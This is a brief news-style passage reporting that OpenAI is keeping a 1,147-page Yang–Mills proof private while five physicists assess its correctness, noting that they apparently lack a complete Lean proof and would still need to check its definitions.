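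OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Their caution suggests that they don't have a complete Lean proof, and even if they had one, they would still have to check its definitions.
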